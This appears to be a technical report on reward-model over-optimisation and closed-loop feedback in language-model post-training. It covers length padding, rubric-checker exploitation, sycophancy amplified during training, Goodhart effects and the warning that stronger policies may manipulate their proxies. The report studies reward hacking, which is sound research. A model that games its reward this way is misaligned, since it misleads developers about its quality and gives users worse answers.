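# Static proxy over-optimisation and closed-loop feedback amplification in language model training

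## How a reward trains a language model, and where a loop can form

Developers train a large language model in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant. Much of this phase consists of giving its answers a numerical score, called the reward, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward usually stands in for something harder to measure, such as whether an answer helped the person who asked, so training can raise the score without improving what it stands for.

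Padded answers illustrate two ways this can happen. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained models against scorers that stayed the same throughout each run. On one set of open-ended questions, average answer length rose from 100 to 230 tokens (words or fragments of words). Among answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained, so almost all of it had come from writing more. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, the model wrote several answers to each prompt and graded them itself, and the researchers trained its successor on the best and worst of them. After two cycles, the average answer was 2.3 times as long.

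In the first experiment, the model's outputs could not change the scorer. In the second, long answers went into the training data for the next model, which then graded the next round. The first arrangement is open to fixed-proxy over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising a fixed stand-in (the proxy reward) while the measure treated as the truth (the gold reward) stalls or falls. The second is a closed loop, in which a model's outputs change the reward or the data used in its later training. A repair suited to one may do little for the other, so it matters which arrangement caused any unwanted drift.

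Padding still earns models undeserved reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists the exploitation of writing style, especially length, as the most common way for a model to earn such reward. The bias can favour long or short answers, depending on the scorer. In tests on school mathematics problems in *One Bias After Another* (2026), a scorer built on the DeBERTa model picked the correct solution 84% of the time when that solution was wordy and 50% when it was concise. A newer scorer from AllenAI picked it 56% of the time when it was wordy and 81% when it was concise.

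### The training pipeline

The standard recipe described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good responses, and the model learns to imitate the responses token by token. Early recipes used about 10,000 such examples. The resulting model is the starting policy. A policy is the language model treated as a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x.

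Next come comparison labels. The policy samples two or more responses to the same prompt, and a judge, human or machine, picks the best. Developers ask for comparisons because people find it hard to give consistent marks on an absolute scale. A second network, the reward model, then learns to predict the choices. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number r(x, y). In the most common version the probability that a judge prefers response y₁ to response y₂ is

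P(y₁ preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, while a gap of 1 gives the higher-scored answer about a 73% chance and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Any feature that distinguishes preferred from rejected answers can help with this, even if it has little to do with quality. In the open-ended questions that Singhal and colleagues used, the longer answer was preferred only slightly more often than the shorter one. The reward model's scores still had a 0.72 correlation with length, and it predicted only 61.5% of held-out choices correctly.

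Once developers have a reward model, they can use it to improve the policy by reinforcement learning. The policy samples responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make responses with better-than-expected scores more probable. The updated policy then samples again. For mathematics or code, a program that checks the answer often replaces the reward model.

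Best-of-n selection is a simpler method that samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. It doesn't have to change the policy's weights. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used it this way for some of the models they showed to raters, usually with n = 16. Developers can also fine-tune the policy on the selected responses, which updates its weights to make similar responses more likely.

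### The objective

Reinforcement learning against a reward model normally maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ ρ).

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is a response sampled from the policy π, and E is the average over both. The reference model ρ is usually the policy as it was before this stage began. The KL divergence, KL(π ‖ ρ), measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)) over the policy's own responses, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

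In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the penalty to each response separately. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the reference to give some answer, the logarithm of that ratio is about 2.3, so with β = 0.1 the answer's reward falls by 0.23. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy's output varied, coherent and close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. The choice of β varies widely. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summarising news and 0.03 for summarising Reddit posts, whereas Bai and colleagues used 0.001 and suspected that they might not need the penalty.

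The objective has an exact solution, in which the policy gives each response a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). A small difference in score can therefore become a large difference in probability. Suppose a concise answer and a padded one are equally likely under the reference model, and the padded one scores 0.2 higher. That gap is small on the scale of Ziegler and colleagues, who normalised rewards to a standard deviation of 1. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the padded answer about seven times as often as the concise one, and with β = 0.03, nearly 800 times as often. Real runs stop well short of the optimum, but they move towards it. The penalty depends only on how much the probabilities change, so it is the same for a shift towards padding as for an equally large shift towards better answers.

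### One round or many

A round is one cycle of collecting outputs, labelling them, and training on the result. The earliest work on language models, by Ziegler and colleagues, included both one-shot and repeated collection. For one-shot collection, they gathered every label on outputs of the original model, trained the reward model once, and kept it fixed. For repeated collection, they continued to send raters new outputs from the policy as it changed, and retrained the reward model 19 more times during a single policy run.

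They found continuous collection hard to manage. A bug in any component broke the whole process, and by the time they had identified a careless rater, some of that person's labels might already have been used to train the reward model. They recommended working in batches instead, which meant collecting labels, training the reward model, freezing it while the policy trained, and then collecting again from the new policy. Bai and colleagues did much the same. For about five weeks, they gave raters updated models roughly every week, pooled the new comparisons with the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies on the pool.

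Training a model in repeated rounds is now common. According to Lambert, leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds, although their developers have not published the full details. The rounds can also be much less than a week apart. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on signals from real users and reports a new checkpoint every five hours.

### Where outputs can return

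More rounds mean more chances for what a model wrote to affect how it learns later. There are four main routes.

The most direct loop runs through the reward itself. Developers compute a frozen reward once and keep it, while a live reward is recomputed from the current policy or its effects. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a pure case of a live reward, in which a response's score is its log-probability under the current policy, r(y|x) = log π(y|x). If one update doubles the probability of an answer, its score at the next iteration rises by log 2, or about 0.69, although the answer is the same and no one has reassessed it. This is amplification, in which more of a behaviour now causes more reward, or more training examples, for it later. The amplified behaviour need not be padding. This reward tends, if anything, to favour short answers, because each extra token multiplies the probability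 of the whole response by a number no greater than one.

A policy's outputs can also affect its later training through the reward model's next training set. When raters compare responses from the current policy and developers refit the reward model to their choices, those responses partly determine what the new reward model learns. If the policy has begun to pad its answers and the raters mark the padding down, the new reward model gives padded answers lower scores. This is correction, a closed loop in which more of a flawed behaviour now leads to less reward for it later. If the raters also mistake length for thoroughness, the new labels repeat the old reward model's error. Bai and colleagues collected new comparisons in the hope of correction, because their reward models were least reliable on high-scoring answers, which were rare in the earlier data.

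A third route leads into the fine-tuning data of a later model. According to Lambert, the Chinese company DeepSeek sampled responses from a partly trained version of its reasoning model R1, filtered them, and assembled a set of about 800,000 examples for the next stage of fine-tuning. Filtering removes responses that fail some check, but the rest are kept whole. Training a model to imitate them makes all their features more likely, including turns of phrase that no one meant to select. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a verbal tic that the company's models had picked up from a reward entered fine-tuning data this way.

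The last route is through the raters. Ziegler and colleagues at first asked for marks from 1 to 10 and noticed that the marks drifted during training as raters adjusted to the samples they were now seeing, but they give no figures. Bai and colleagues suggest that a similar effect may partly explain why the gaps between certain models had narrowed since an earlier study. Their raters had lately been talking mostly to better models and may have come to expect more, though Bai and colleagues think the main cause was a change in how they sampled text. Asking raters for comparisons removes drift in the marks, but it doesn't help if months of reading a model's prose change which of two answers a person prefers.

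### The inner sampling cycle

Every reinforcement learning run also contains a cycle, even when the reward function never changes. The policy samples responses, the update makes some of them more likely, and the updated policy produces the next samples. This report does not count that cycle as a closed loop, because the samples are discarded after the current update and a given answer to a given prompt earns the same reward throughout training.

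The inner cycle can still make a behaviour grow in a way that looks self-reinforcing. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived an equation for it that turned out to be the Price equation of evolutionary biology. Let s be 1 for an answer that has some trait and 0 for one that lacks it, and let ω be an answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The change in the trait's average level is then the covariance of ω and s. If a share p of answers now has the trait, this works out as

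change in p = p(1 − p)(ω₁ − ω₀),

where ω₁ and ω₀ are the average values of ω for answers with and without the trait. The factor p(1 − p) is about 0.01 when 1% of answers are padded and 0.25 when half of them are. With the same advantage per answer, padding spreads some 25 times faster at the halfway point than at the start. It slows down again only when few unpadded answers remain. A slow start followed by a steep climb is therefore what a frozen reward can produce by itself, and a steepening curve is poor evidence of a closed loop.

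An experiment by Soubki and colleagues shows that the inner cycle can greatly amplify a trait that is not part of the reward. They trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic prompts in which the user passed on a suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Each run had 100 updates, each using 16 new questions and eight responses per question. When at least half the suggestions in training were right, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the evaluation. The reward function stayed the same throughout, but agreeing with the user coincided with being correct often enough for agreement to become more common.

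The boundary is less clear when developers sample in large batches. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model in three iterations. In each iteration, the model wrote new answers, a separate reward model scored them, and researchers trained the model on the resulting preferences. This procedure belongs with the inner cycle, because the latest model writes every batch afresh and an outside scorer judges it, much as in a reinforcement learning run with three very large steps. One could still call it a closed loop, since each batch of data depends on the model before it. Without a length penalty, answers had grown by the third iteration to about three times the length of GPT-4's. That growth is at least as striking as what Yuan and colleagues saw in a model that graded itself, so the loop may have contributed little to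 the lengthening in their experiment.

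## Over-optimising a reward that stays fixed

Let t measure how hard developers optimise, such as the number of reinforcement learning updates or the n in best-of-n, and let P(t) and G(t) be the average proxy and gold rewards of the resulting policy. Fixed-proxy over-optimisation begins at t* if the proxy reward function stays the same and, beyond t*, P keeps rising while G levels off or drops.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar definition for methods that pick among sampled answers, but counts only a drop in performance on the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) includes both outcomes and names them after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. In the weak form, pushing the measure further is useless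 for the goal, and in the strong form it is harmful. Overshooting therefore wastes computing time in the weak case, while in the strong case it leaves the developer with a worse model than an earlier checkpoint.

Three conditions are necessary for this failure. First, the proxy must make errors, meaning that it scores some answer above another with a higher gold reward. If the proxy were just the gold reward on a different scale, best-of-n would pick the same answers under either. Second, the policy must be able to reach those errors. Suppose a reward model gives its highest score to a string of gibberish that the policy writes once in a trillion samples. Best-of-16 will almost never find it, but reinforcement learning may reach it gradually if each small step towards gibberish raises the score. Third, the proxy must stay fixed during the run. Gold reward can also fall when developers update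 the proxy, but then the updates are a possible cause. Even when all three conditions hold, gold reward may keep rising, because small or scattered errors only slow the rise.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) provides a recent example. For each medical or scientific question, a language model checked an answer against a list of criteria, and the policy's reward was the weighted share it met. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the reward rose almost to the end of training, while scores from a panel of three stronger models levelled off. At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues also examined the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit. On medical questions, all three panel models rejected 39% of these new credits at first and 65% by the end. In the same run, the policy's score on HealthBench, a separate medical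 benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

A stronger checker kept the share of rejected credits at 15–21% on medical questions, with no upward trend. But judges who compared answers without the checklist preferred those from the model before training. Whether a policy has over-optimised therefore depends on which evaluation is treated as the gold standard.

### Measuring the rise and fall

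Most later work builds on an experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Tracking gold reward through many runs with human raters would have required a very large number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of the raters. This gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. They used it to produce 100,000 synthetic comparisons between pairs of the policy's answers, always labelling the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They held back 10% of the comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models on the rest, in sizes from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

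They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each frozen proxy and scored the results with the gold model. Some runs used reinforcement learning, nearly always with no KL penalty. Others used best-of-n, with n as high as 60,000. As their measure of distance from the starting policy they took d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n they could calculate the divergence from n alone:

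KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Choosing the best of 16 answers moves the policy about 1.8 nats from where it started. Choosing the best of 1,000 moves it about 5.9 nats, and choosing the best of 60,000 moves it about 10.

Under both methods gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing. Two short formulas fit the gold curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

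Here R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, on a scale where the gold scores have a standard deviation of 1. The constant a controls how steeply R rises, and b controls how much the curve bends. Both depend on the proxy and the method, so values of b for best-of-n and reinforcement learning are not comparable.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n law when they had data only up to n = 1,000. It then passed a demanding test by predicting the scores up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning law is less certain. They chose it because it fitted and extrapolated better than the alternatives they tried, but it can't be right very close to the start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite.

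Both laws describe averages over many prompts, and results on single prompts are less regular. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the one that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was an answer about a tornado, and over-optimisation was visible because the proxy score rose to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes with a gold score of 0.55. That is higher than the sponge's gold score, which suggests that the gold model does not score riddles reliably either.

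### Where the peak lies

R peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the height is a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives the peak's position, a/(2b), as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b·log d − b, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1. At that point a − b·log d equals b, so the height is b·d.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
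|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | d(a − b·d) | d(a − b·log d) |
| Peak at d = | a/(2b) | exp(a/b − 1) |
| Height of peak | a²/(4b) | b·exp(a/b − 1) |
| Back to the starting level at d = | a/b | exp(a/b) |

For example, in a reinforcement learning run with a = 1 and b = 0.4, a/b is 2.5, so gold reward peaks where log d = 1.5, at a d of about 4.5 and a KL divergence of about 20 nats. Gold reward there is 0.4 × 4.48, or about 1.8 standard deviations above the start. It returns to zero where log d = 2.5, at a divergence of about 148 nats. At that point the policy is no better than the one the developers began with, although its proxy reward has risen throughout.

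The top of this curve is broad. Stopping at 10 nats gives a gold reward of 1.71 and stopping at 40 gives 1.66, so a developer who misses the peak by a factor of two loses less than 8% of the gain. Locating the peak even roughly is difficult, because its position depends exponentially on a/b. Lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to about 106 and raises the gold reward there from 1.8 to 3.1. The proxy reward doesn't help locate the peak, since it keeps rising on both sides.

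KL divergence also can't be used to compare how much different methods have optimised. Reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n to produce the same improvement and the same over-optimisation. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

### What moves the peak

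Larger reward models pushed the peak higher and further out. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, the constant *a* barely changed and *b* shrank as the proxy grew. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found a similar benefit with newer models. Its proxies were language models that read two stories and named the better one, and its gold measure was a frozen 32-billion-parameter judge. When the proxy judges gave only a verdict, a 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak gold Elo rating (a score calculated from wins and losses) of 1488 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1549 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1719 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. Enlarging a judge can therefore help even when it is already bigger than the policy.

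More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave no higher gold score than one pass, while one pass over 8,000 gave a substantially higher one. Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how a and b depend on the amount of data.

They also suspected that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and data, and found weak evidence for this. The experiments of Raychev and colleagues count against using held-out accuracy as a general guide. Judges that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of stories, but verdict-only judges produced the policy with the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. Raychev and colleagues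 had also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. But the pattern also appeared within one kind, where a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of itself with 82.3%.

The evidence on policy size is mixed. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, expecting the larger one to find the proxy's errors sooner. It started higher and gained less, but the KL divergence at which gold reward peaked and the gap between proxy and gold were almost the same for both. Mahmoud and colleagues also saw little effect. Across policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of wrongly credited criteria started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. But when Raychev and colleagues used reasoning judges, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter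 one around step 320, while smaller policies were still near their best when the recorded window ended. This doesn't outright contradict Gao and colleagues' result, because they measured optimisation by KL divergence rather than steps, and a larger policy may diverge further in each step. Still, a stopping point tuned on a small policy may come too late for a large one.

### Why the curve bends

Gao and colleagues interpreted their constants with an existing classification of Goodhart effects into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial types.

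Regressional effects come from noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of rational agents, treats them as the easiest type to overcome and gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height correlates only imperfectly with ability, so players chosen for extreme height are less exceptional in ability than in height. Khalaf and colleagues compare best-of-n to an auction, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the same effect in models that control robots, where drawing more candidates increasingly favoured those whose predicted scores were too high.

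Noise of this kind does not normally make gold reward fall. Suppose the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with a mean of zero. The average gold reward of answers with proxy score x is then

x · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the noise varies as much as the gold reward, answers with a proxy score of 2 have an average gold reward of 1, and answers with a proxy score of 4 have an average of 2. The average gold reward rises only half as fast as the proxy score, but it never starts to fall. Gao and colleagues therefore interpret the constant a as reflecting regressional effects, which make gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy.

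Extremal effects arise when optimisation produces answers outside the range on which the reward model was trained. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher even when extra text no longer helps. Once the extra text does harm, gold reward falls while the proxy reward rises. Gao and colleagues expected extremal effects to be the main cause of the downturn, and so of b. Larger reward models have a smaller b, which fits this explanation because they may generalise better to unfamiliar answers.

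Causal effects occur when a feature accompanies quality without producing it. For example, informative answers may be both long and good, but padding an answer makes it longer without adding information. Gao and colleagues expected these effects to look much like noise in their data, with the proxy score rising without a matching gain in the gold score. Such effects can slow the rise in the gold score, but something else must lower quality for the score to fall.

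In the adversarial type, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that the laws may break down for models that can. One reason is that, as they point out, a very small but well-aimed change to a policy can alter its behaviour substantially while adding little KL. A policy that targeted the reward model's worst errors could therefore reach them at a KL distance where the fitted curve still predicts improvement. Gao and colleagues also thought that such manipulation might appear abruptly, which a smooth curve fitted to weaker policies could not predict. Their largest policy had 6 billion parameters, so the warning applies to any current frontier model.

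The claim that noise cannot bend the curve can fail when errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values turn up far more often than in a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if such errors are independent of quality, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, then demanding an ever higher proxy score eventually brings average quality back to the level of the base model. This happens because a moderately high score is a sign of quality, but an enormous one is almost always the result of an extreme error. If the errors are light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps growing instead.

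El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that, under heavy-tailed error, a proxy whose correlation with the goal is 0.99 may be too weak for selecting anything narrower than the top 14% of candidates. Best-of-16 is already narrower than that, selecting roughly the top 6%.

Kwa and colleagues also checked two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 answers sampled from a chat model, the larger model's scores looked close to normally distributed. The evidence from random strings of tokens was more ambiguous, but consistent with light tails. This favours extremal effects as the explanation for over-optimisation of ordinary reward models. The evidence isn't conclusive, because tests of the total score reveal the error's tail only indirectly, and Kwa and colleagues think that in practice a reward model's errors probably do depend on quality.

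Gold reward can also follow shapes other than a rise and fall. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem under which gold reward in best-of-n changes direction at most once, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The result holds when average quality also changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. If quality rose and fell repeatedly as the proxy score increased, the gold reward curve could have several turns, and a developer who stopped at the first peak would not know whether a higher one came later.

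### Preference training without a reward model

Direct preference methods, which became popular soon after the work of Gao and colleagues, skip the separate reward model. They train the policy π directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The policy defines an implicit reward, β·log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)), which is high for answers that are more likely under the policy than under the reference model ρ.

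In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether direct alignment methods show the same rise and fall. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β. Their gold measure was the win rate, meaning how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. With a loose constraint, runs often peaked a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data and then deteriorated. The smallest model deteriorated most, while the largest did better and showed little or no decline with IPO.

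The reinforcement learning law fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n law, fitted them about as well as the reinforcement learning law did. The data therefore support a curve that bends in d, but they don't favour a logarithm over a quadratic.

A small example from Rafailov and colleagues shows how this can happen even without a reward model. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one comparison that favours the first over the second and another that favours the second over the first. The training objective depends only on the relative probabilities of those two answers. A policy that gives each of them a probability of one half satisfies it, but so does a policy that puts almost all its probability on the third answer, which no one has judged. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible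 answers, so training leaves a lot of room for probability to shift onto unjudged ones.

The failure in these experiments is over-optimisation of a fixed proxy, with a frozen dataset in place of a frozen reward model. The implicit reward changes with every update, but the comparisons were collected in advance, and nothing the policy wrote during training was added to them.

### How much a set of comparisons can support

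The missing rule for data size arrived in September 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat the problem as one of picking the best item from a large pool with limited information. Each possible answer has a quality drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A share p of all answers suits any given prompt. The developer has M comparisons and may move the policy at most K nats from the base model. The average gain in quality then cannot exceed

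σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The formula contains two limits on the gain. First, a policy that stays within K nats of its starting point can gain at most σ√(2K), however good its information. Second, M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and give no information about the rest, so the developer is in effect choosing among about 2pM informed candidates. The best of N draws from a normal distribution lies at most about σ√(2 log N) above the mean, which grows very slowly with N. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, this second limit is about 4.2 standard deviations, and ten times as many comparisons raise it to 4.7.

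Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of training data. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n selection could reach at any n. This peak grew in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

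Plain log M, which accounted for 99.0%, was much harder to distinguish from √(log M). The difference was not statistically significant for the smallest proxy, and when the labels were noisy, plain log M fitted that proxy very slightly better. With clean labels, the square root fitted the two larger proxies better. The experiments are good evidence that returns to data diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

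For small distances, the new result agrees with the older law for best-of-n, in which gold reward initially grows in proportion to d, the square root of KL. The new result adds a stopping rule, under which the allowed KL should grow with log(pM), because a smaller limit leaves information unused and a larger one can't raise the ceiling. Nobody knows p for a real set of prompts, so the rule can be used to decide how the limit should grow with the data, but not to set its size in nats.

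The theory explains why gold reward stops rising better than it explains why gold reward falls. It bounds the best gain that any policy could extract from the data, and past the limit that gain stops increasing but does not fall. How far gold reward drops depends on how badly a particular reward model misjudges unfamiliar answers, which b measures in the older laws. Aouad and colleagues also trained no policies. They selected from or reweighted 8,192 sampled answers per prompt, which keeps best-of-n within about 8 nats of the base model. Whether reinforcement learning follows the same rule at several times that distance remains untested.

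### What the design leaves out

Replacing people with a gold model makes these experiments affordable, but the gold model is only a stand-in for human judgement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up does not capture any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Raychev and colleagues found an example when they read one policy's stories. At the policy's peak gold rating, 94% of its stories began with the same line. A judge that compares two stories at a time cannot penalise repetition across thousands of them.

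The rise and fall also occurs when outputs are scored against known answers instead of by a learned gold model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy under several fixed reward models improved at first as n grew and then declined.

The more important omission is feedback. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model labelled the comparisons before optimisation began. Afterwards it scored the policy's answers only for the record, and nothing the policy wrote could change the proxy, the comparisons or the gold model. The experiment included neither drifting raters nor fresh labels on the new policy's answers. Gao and colleagues extended their law to repeated rounds algebraically but didn't run any. Because the experiment excluded feedback, it establishes that a fixed reward can produce the whole rise and fall on its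 own, but its fitted constants can't be used to estimate how much feedback would add.

Leaving out feedback loops may also make a proxy's errors seem less extreme than they are in use. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that feedback between an algorithm and its surroundings can produce heavy-tailed errors. If so, a reward model whose errors look light-tailed in a static test could still have heavy-tailed errors once its outputs change the setting in which people use it.

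## Rewards that depend on the model being trained

In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, nothing the policy wrote could change its reward. In a closed loop it can. Let rₜ(x, y) be the reward that answer y to prompt x earns in round t, and let π₀, π₁, π₂ and so on be the successive policies. A frozen reward is the same function in every round. In a closed loop,

rₜ(x, y) = F(x, y; π₀, …, πₜ₋₁),

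where πₜ₋₁ is the policy that enters round t and F depends on at least one of the policies listed. The dependence has to be causal, which means that if an earlier policy had written something else, the same answer would now earn a different reward. Suppose developers replace their reward model on a date they chose in advance. The reward changes between rounds, but there is no loop, because the replacement would have happened whatever the policy wrote. For loops that run through recycled training data, the definition is the same with the training set in place of the reward.

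A training loop can amplify or correct a behaviour such as padding, depending on how the behaviour's frequency affects its later reward. Let s be the share of answers that show the behaviour in one round, and let A be its advantage in the next, meaning the average reward of answers with the behaviour minus the average reward of answers without it. If raising s raises A, the loop amplifies the behaviour. If raising s lowers A and the behaviour is a flaw, the loop corrects it. The same loop can amplify one behaviour and correct another, for instance when raters tire of padding but come to like flattery. A behaviour can also decline in an amplifying loop. If padded answers receive lower rewards than concise ones, padding becomes rarer, and its disadvantage increases as it does.

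### Performative prediction

The general theory of such loops comes from *Performative Prediction* (2020), in which Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied predictions that change what they predict. For example, a traffic forecast can send drivers onto other roads. In their framework, deploying a model with parameters θ produces data from a distribution D(θ), and developers then retrain on that data. A performatively stable model has the lowest possible loss on the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when every model is evaluated on the data that its own deployment would produce.

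Stable and optimal models can differ. Suppose readers get used to a chatbot's style, so that when its answers are L tokens long, they come to prefer a length of 100 + 0.5L. Let the loss be half the squared gap between the actual and preferred lengths, plus 10 per token for reading time. A developer who treats the readers' preference as fixed will choose a length 10 tokens below it. Starting from 100 tokens, successive rounds of retraining give lengths of 140, 160, 170 and 175, approaching the stable point of 180, where the loss is 1,850. The optimum is 160, where the loss is 1,800. Retraining reaches the optimum in the second round but then passes it, because readers who are used to 160 tokens prefer 180, so the developer chooses 170.

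Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

sensitivity × smoothness < curvature.

Sensitivity measures how far the data shift when the parameters change by one unit. Smoothness limits how fast the slope of the loss can change, and curvature measures how sharply the loss rises around its minimum. In the example, the sensitivity is 0.5 and the other two constants are 1, so each round halves the remaining distance to the stable point. If the readers' preferred length rose by 1.2 tokens for every token added to the answers, the condition would fail and they would grow longer without limit.

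This guarantee does not cover a reward for self-agreement. A policy that always gives the same answer to a question has perfect self-agreement, so further training on this reward leaves it unchanged. Every possible answer, right or wrong, therefore has its own stable point, and the starting policy determines which one training approaches.

### One example with a frozen and a live reward

Suppose a policy gives three answers to a question with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and each answer's reward equals its probability. An answer would earn this reward on average if it scored 1 whenever a second sample from the policy agreed with it. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyse this reward under natural policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning that measures the size of an update by how much it changes the policy's probabilities. For a small set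 of answers the rule is simple. The logarithm of each answer's probability grows at a rate equal to its reward minus the average reward. The average cancels when one compares two answers, which leaves

rate of change of log(p₁/p₂) = r₁ − r₂.

If developers compute the rewards once and freeze them, the log-odds of answer one over answer two grow at a constant rate of 0.40 − 0.35 = 0.05. If they instead keep recomputing the rewards from the model being trained, the rate equals the current gap between the two answers' probabilities. This gap also starts at 0.05, but it widens as answer one becomes more likely.

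| Time | Probability of answer one (frozen) | Growth rate of log-odds (frozen) | Probability of answer one (live) | Growth rate of log-odds (live) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Answer one passes 90% shortly after time 7 with the live reward and just after time 41 with the frozen reward. The comparison uses log-odds because the factor p(1 − p), which Soubki and colleagues derived for the inner sampling cycle, can make probabilities accelerate under either reward. Log-odds remove that effect, so any remaining acceleration comes from the change in the reward.

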